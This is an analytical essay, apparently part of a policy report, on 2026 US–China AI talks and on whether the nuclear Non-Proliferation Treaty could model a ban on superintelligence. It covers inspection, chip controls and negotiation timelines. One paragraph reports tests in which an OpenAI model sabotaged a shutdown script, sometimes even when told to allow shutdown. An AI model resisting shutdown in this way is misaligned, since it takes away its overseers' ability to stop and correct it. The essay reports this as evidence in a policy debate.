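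President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump. The talks took place alongside trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them "candid, in-depth and constructive". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News.

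On 25 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November. The name is a small example of separate interpretation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Chinese officials, however, have kept referring to artificial intelligence.

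The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might trigger an alert. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

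Bessent described a slightly broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues suggest. In a 24 November article in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, Gilad Abiri wanted the next discussion to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Neither idea would limit how powerful the systems could become.

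Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account is vaguer. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control" but does not mention military decisions.

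No written statement from the meeting contained the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the more basic question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. By contrast, Foster gave Roshchin his interpretations in writing, so both sides knew which points they were choosing not to dispute.

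Competition over chips makes further agreement harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's use of advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Under the website draft, only countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, so Beijing would presumably expect Washington to lift its restrictions if China joined. But Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead.

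Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports. Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November and are preparing for it through their trade talks, according to the United Daily News. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

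## Objections to the comparison, and what would settle them

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics usually object that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies develop it and that it is hard to detect. Hatz answers that the comparison can still be useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but a government thinking of copying the NPT's drafting procedure would need to know which differences could make the procedure fail.

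### Limits on other countries and limits on oneself

The NPT's drafters kept their nuclear weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would bind the United States and China from the first day, and they would probably give up more than anyone else. The table compares the main duties in the NPT with those in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

| Duty | Who bears it under the NPT | Who would bear it under the AI agreement |
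|---|---|---|
| Not to build the dangerous thing | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Every party |
| To stop work already under way | None of the nuclear-weapon states | Every party, but mainly the United States and China |
| Not to supply outsiders | Nuclear-weapon states, for weapons; every party, for nuclear material without safeguards | Every party, for AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| To admit inspectors | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Every party with large clusters of AI chips |
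| To get permission for civil work | Nobody | Anyone training a model with more than 10²² FLOP, who would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| To restrict research | Nobody | Every party |

McDonnell (2023) shows why this difference matters in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of three US–Soviet attempts to cooperate on nuclear risks, written for the American defence research organisation CNA. He concluded that such cooperation tends to last when neither side expects to gain on the other, both take a long view, and cheating is hard to hide. The agreement on Article I easily met the first condition. It left NATO's existing arrangements alone, and the United States gave up only the Multilateral Force, which President Johnson had stopped believing in by the end of 1964. A halt to AI training would affect the two sides less evenly, and Scher and colleagues list the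 loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

The SALT agreements of May 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals without needing any other country to sign, may therefore be a better precedent. One agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, allowed each country two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. Each government checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

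SALT's drafters faced a task closer to drafting an AI ban, but the accords had a weakness that an AI treaty could easily repeat. They limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile. A treaty that capped the computation used in training but ignored better algorithms would have the same gap.

But SALT is not a model for restraining other countries. In 1972 no third country could upset the balance by building a few missiles, whereas a US–Chinese pause in AI might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. An AI ban would therefore have to limit the two leading countries, as SALT did, and also stop others from catching up, as the NPT was meant to do with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never tried to do both at once. India had asked them in 1965 to limit their own arsenals in the same agreement, but they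 finished the NPT before they began the SALT talks.

Scher and colleagues point to other cases in which great powers restrained themselves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships its members had to scrap, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. They also cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning something that does not yet exist. That precedent is weak because nobody expected those lasers to decide a war, while both governments think AI may decide which of them is the stronger power.

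The test of this objection is whether either government offers a limit that would hold back its own companies. Neither has so far. An offer by the United States would be stronger evidence, since it has the most to lose.

### Whether the country that is behind would sign

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) gives a reason to doubt that SALT could come early. He says the superpowers reached no such agreements until the 1970s because the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues make a similar argument about the NPT. They think it became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other, and they expect no multilateral AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be.

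It is easy to confuse the argument that the NPT required the two countries to be equally armed with the argument that it required each to be vulnerable to the other. The United States still had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union when they agreed on Article I in 1966, so the treaty did not require equality. It may have required mutual vulnerability, because by then each country could do the other terrible damage.

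Ferguson still wants an AI arms control agreement, and thinks China needs one now because it is behind. He argues that Beijing has reason to fear an American cyberattack while the United States has the better models. He has some support from March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing if the United States and Britain would stop too, although American weapons were more advanced and a freeze would have preserved the American lead. McDonnell finds the offer puzzling, but it shows that the weaker side sometimes proposes a freeze.

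Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also think that China wants limits because it is behind, but they expect it to cheat. In the paper, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that American companies would obey a treaty because the courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people for as long as they can.

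The Soviet record partly supports them. Moscow ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections. It also built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but American satellites spotted it, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down. The Soviet Union was willing to cheat in both cases, but the United States could detect the radar more easily than the weapons programme.

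So the dispute about Chinese intentions becomes a dispute about inspection. A simple way to learn something would be for China and the United States each to open one large data centre to the other's inspectors for a few months. A refusal by either government would not prove that it meant to cheat, because it might be protecting military or commercial secrets, but it would make Dodge and Hochberg's case harder to answer.

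### A danger both governments fear

In the 1960s both superpowers had something to fear from third countries, though at first they had different countries in mind. When Rusk and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, discussed the subject in February 1964, Dobrynin mentioned Germany, and Rusk said Washington was mainly concerned about China. McDonnell argues that after the Chinese test that October, the superpowers came to share the larger fear that one new nuclear power would lead to another.

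No country plays West Germany's part today. Scher and colleagues worry about the next competitor, but Ferguson notes that the European Union really has only one AI company, France's Mistral, whose best model ranked 114th on the leaderboard he consulted. Fear of a French competitor seems unlikely to bring Washington and Beijing together.

A more likely equivalent is criminals and terrorists. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent said that the two countries would discuss how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings Institution, 2026). This is the shared danger that an American official has named, but it suggests a treaty on guarding powerful models, under which the United States and China could keep building them.

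Ferguson proposes something of this kind, in which the United States and China would use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos out of other hands. The American company Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, after the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and gave it only to selected organisations. Ferguson's proposal would resemble the NPT more closely than a ban on superintelligence does, and as with the NPT, the two drafters would keep what they denied to everyone else.

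One difficulty with the proposal is timing. According to Ferguson, Anthropic expected open-source and foreign developers to match Mythos within six to eighteen months, a period that began to run out in October 2026. The other difficulty, which MacCarthy and Schonander point out, is that nearly all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them. Beijing uses open models to spread Chinese technology and would treat pressure to stop as an attack on its industry. A government that publishes its models cannot also keep them from nonstate actors, so the shared fear conflicts with a Chinese interest, and with an American one, since the Trump administration has also encouraged open models.

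The remaining candidate is AI itself. In 1987 President Reagan told the United Nations that the world's differences would quickly vanish in the face of an alien threat, and Ferguson ends his paper by warning of an "alien intelligence" that people have built for themselves. If both governments believed that a superintelligence would escape anyone's control, neither would want to build one first or want the other to build one.

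But partial belief might not be enough. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests by Palisade Research in which an OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. (The paper discloses that an AI model, Claude 4.7, wrote most of the section containing these figures.) Dodge and Hochberg conclude that models may be starting to protect themselves, yet they still want the United States to go as fast as it can. A government that thinks superintelligence is dangerous but controllable has a reason to build it first, whereas neither superpower had a comparable reason to want a West German bomb.

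An official American or Chinese statement that losing control of AI is a danger in either country's laboratories would be evidence of a common fear. The agreements so far, on nuclear weapons and military decisions, concern how people use AI, not loss of control. It took China's nuclear test to make the United States and the Soviet Union focus on proliferation, and a serious AI accident might make governments focus on loss of control.

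### What inspectors could count

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) raise the objection to the nuclear model that matters most for a treaty drafter. In their AI Frontiers article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, they argue that non-proliferation works like an export cartel, which needs an ingredient that only its members can supply. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition. Among the ingredients of AI, chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. A trained model is software, which people can copy without limit.

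A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had already argued the opposite, that AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on finite physical inputs. The chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use.

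These advantages may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that they have a half-life of five to ten years. They also describe leaks in the controls: three men were charged in Singapore in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. These leaks are also evidence against Dodge and Hochberg's own plan, which depends on the same controls. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to help find smuggled chips, but now it has good reason to welcome them.

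Horowitz and Kahn also object that it is harder to draw a line for AI, which becomes useful by degrees, than for nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception if its creator gained a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. That is a large concession for a treaty on superintelligence. But the difficulty returns with enforcement, because inspectors would apply a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model just below it would be almost as good as one just above. The NPT's drafters had an easier job because they could ask whether a country had exploded a device by 1 January 1967.

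The size of a data centre partly determines how well inspectors could apply such a number. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find one with 100,000 advanced chips from its buildings and power use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 might be quite difficult to find. Their draft would require governments to find clusters of more than 16 chips.

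Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips were doing. Training a new model requires much faster connections between chips than running an existing one, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could hinder training by permitting only slow cables. They could also measure power and heat, install tamper-proof cameras, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. The most convenient solution would be a mechanism on each chip that reported how the chip was used or let someone switch it off remotely. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a version able to withstand secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and did not shorten the estimate.

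They are less confident about checking how an existing model is used. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. Models have improved a great deal since, so a treaty written now would probably have to cover some uses of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Private ownership seems a smaller obstacle than critics suggest. Companies own many of the plants under IAEA safeguards. The agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each American commercial nuclear power plant. In 1998, Congress passed a law to make American companies comply with the ban on chemical weapons.

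Government secrets would be harder to deal with. The draft would allow lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, where a government would presumably hide a forbidden project. McDonnell advises making inspection intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that it enables spying. That balance may not exist for AI, because the code and data that reveal a forbidden training run are also what a rival would most like to steal.

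The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 is a warning about promising verification too early. When it began, most American experts believed that enough well-placed seismic sensors could detect a Soviet test. By January 1959, results from the last American tests before the moratorium suggested that explosions were easier to hide than they had thought. The United States therefore wanted many inspections on Soviet soil, but in June 1961 Nikita Khrushchev would allow no more than three a year. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

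The 1963 treaty dealt with the problem by leaving out underground tests. An AI treaty could similarly ban only the largest training runs, which inspectors have the best chance of detecting, and leave the rest until detection improved. But underground testing continued for decades, and smaller training runs might still produce dangerous models.

Engineers could settle much of this without waiting for diplomats. One team could try to train a model in secret on a cluster of chips, while another tried to detect the training using only the methods a treaty would allow. The comparison with fissile material would look much better if the inspectors usually succeeded. If they failed even with full access to the building, the limit would be unenforceable however it was worded.

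### Exchanging practices without a treaty

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the U.S. and Chinese governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce particular risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. They do not want the two governments to negotiate limits on AI or trade concessions. They say the governments should not aim at "a binding treaty, or even shared norms", though elsewhere they allow that the talks might eventually cover red lines and restrictions on releasing models, once trust has improved.

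They cite Biden and Xi's statement about human control of nuclear weapons. In their view, each government already wanted to keep that control, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. They also blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting partly on mismatched delegations, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

Their advice suits the present state of relations, and the early history of the NPT fits it better than they might expect. McDonnell shows that the Multilateral Force was already dying inside the American government and NATO before Washington offered to rule it out, so the American concession in Article I was close to something Washington would have done anyway. He also recommends some of the same tactics, including keeping the subject separate from other disputes and not negotiating in public.

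The Soviets, however, would not rely on the Multilateral Force to collapse on its own, and wanted a text that prevented anyone from reviving it. An exchange of good practice cannot provide that guarantee, and it gives neither government a reason to stop doing something it wants to do. If regular technical meetings led Washington and Beijing to adopt the same tests before releasing models, and to delay a release when a model failed, MacCarthy and Schonander would be right that governments can achieve a good deal without a treaty. If the tests never delayed a release, that would suggest they were wrong.

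### Whether diplomats could keep up

The NPT took about 34.5 months from the first American draft to signature. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles roughly every four months. Researchers measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. At that rate, a negotiation as long as the NPT's would cover about 8.6 doublings, so that by the end AI could complete tasks nearly 400 times as long as at the beginning. Other periods give very different results:

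| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test-halt declaration to start of moratorium, March to November 1958 | 7 | 1.8 | 3 times |
| First identical NPT drafts to signature, August 1967 to July 1968 | 10 | 2.6 | 6 times |
| First American NPT draft to agreement on Article I, August 1965 to November 1966 | 15 | 3.8 | 14 times |
| SALT talks, November 1969 to May 1972 | 30 | 7.6 | 190 times |
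| First American NPT draft to signature, August 1965 to July 1968 | 34.5 | 8.6 | 400 times |
| First American NPT draft to entry into force, August 1965 to March 1970 | 54.5 | 13.6 | 12,600 times |

These figures illustrate the problem but are not a forecast. They are very sensitive to the doubling time. METR, a research group that measures AI systems on such tasks, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Over 34.5 months, the faster rate multiplies the starting value by about 3,500 and the slower one by about 40.

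Nobody can yet check the upper end of the curve either. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A 400-fold increase from 16 hours would mean tasks that take a person about three years of full-time work, far longer than any METR has tested.

The length of a task is also a poor measure of danger. METR usually reports the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and the tasks are mostly software work. A system could improve greatly at such work without coming close to superintelligence, and a dangerous ability might appear without much change in METR's figure. The NPT's timetable also depended on circumstances. Moscow waited six weeks because of a war in the Middle East, and Washington waited two months for its allies. Frightened governments might move faster, though agreeing on how to inspect each other could slow them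 down.

The objection still has some force, because the problem it describes makes a training limit more likely to be out of date by the time the two governments signed. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests suggests an answer: stop first and negotiate afterwards. It took seven months to arrange and lasted almost three years without a treaty. But it collapsed before the governments could agree on inspections, and both sides had rushed through extra tests before it started. AI companies might likewise rush through training runs before a pause.

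The talks between the United States and China give a small indication of how quickly the two countries can work. After Trump and Xi met in mid-May 2026, their governments took until late September, slightly more than one doubling, to announce the incident channel. Even a simple binding limit would have to be agreed much faster than that pace implies.

### What other countries could bargain with

Non-nuclear states had formal ways to put pressure on the NPT's drafters. The treaty could not take effect until forty of them had ratified it, and the co-chairmen wanted a large majority in the General Assembly. The United States and China could bring a treaty between themselves into force without anyone else's ratification, as Washington and Moscow did with SALT. The Assembly might vote on such a treaty, but the vote would have no legal effect on it.

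The American–Chinese council that Scher and colleagues propose would decide by consensus. It could let selected governments join debates and see sensitive information, but not vote. NATO did something similar in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, proposed what became the Nuclear Planning Group, in which allied ministers discussed how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. McDonnell credits the group with helping West Germany accept the end of the Multilateral Force. By September 1966 the German chancellor was no longer pressing for shared weapons and instead wanted a say in how NATO deterred an attack.

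A voice may satisfy governments that depend on one of the two powers for protection. Others would look for leverage, and the chip industry is the best place to find it. The Netherlands could threaten to refuse to help track ASML's machines, and South Korea could make the same threat over memory chips. So far the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China largely at American urging, which suggests that a country can have a bottleneck and still find it hard to use independently. Ferguson doubts that Washington can keep counting on a Dutch company to enforce its sanctions while transatlantic relations are so poor.

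Countries with neither chips nor advanced AI companies would have less power than Mexico had in 1967. Hatz cites a warning from Emery-Xu and colleagues that agreements led by a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality. Critics have made the same complaint about the nuclear regime. Countries without the technology could refuse to join, but then the members would stop selling them AI chips. India refused to join the NPT and eventually got reactors and fuel anyway. The AI draft leaves less room for such an exception, because it treats a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable to a mass nuclear attack.

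That same fear would give a few outsiders more bargaining power than India had. A non-member able to train a very large model could undo the agreement, so the two powers would have to offer it good terms or threaten it convincingly. The number of such countries is the best guide to how much the rest of the world could win in negotiations. If chipmaking spreads over the next five to ten years, more governments will be able to bargain and inspection will become harder.

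Taiwan is the most awkward case. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would sit on the council running the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan says it is bound by the NPT's principles and admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States. China tolerates this arrangement for reactors, but it would also have to tolerate it for the chip factories that supply its main rival.
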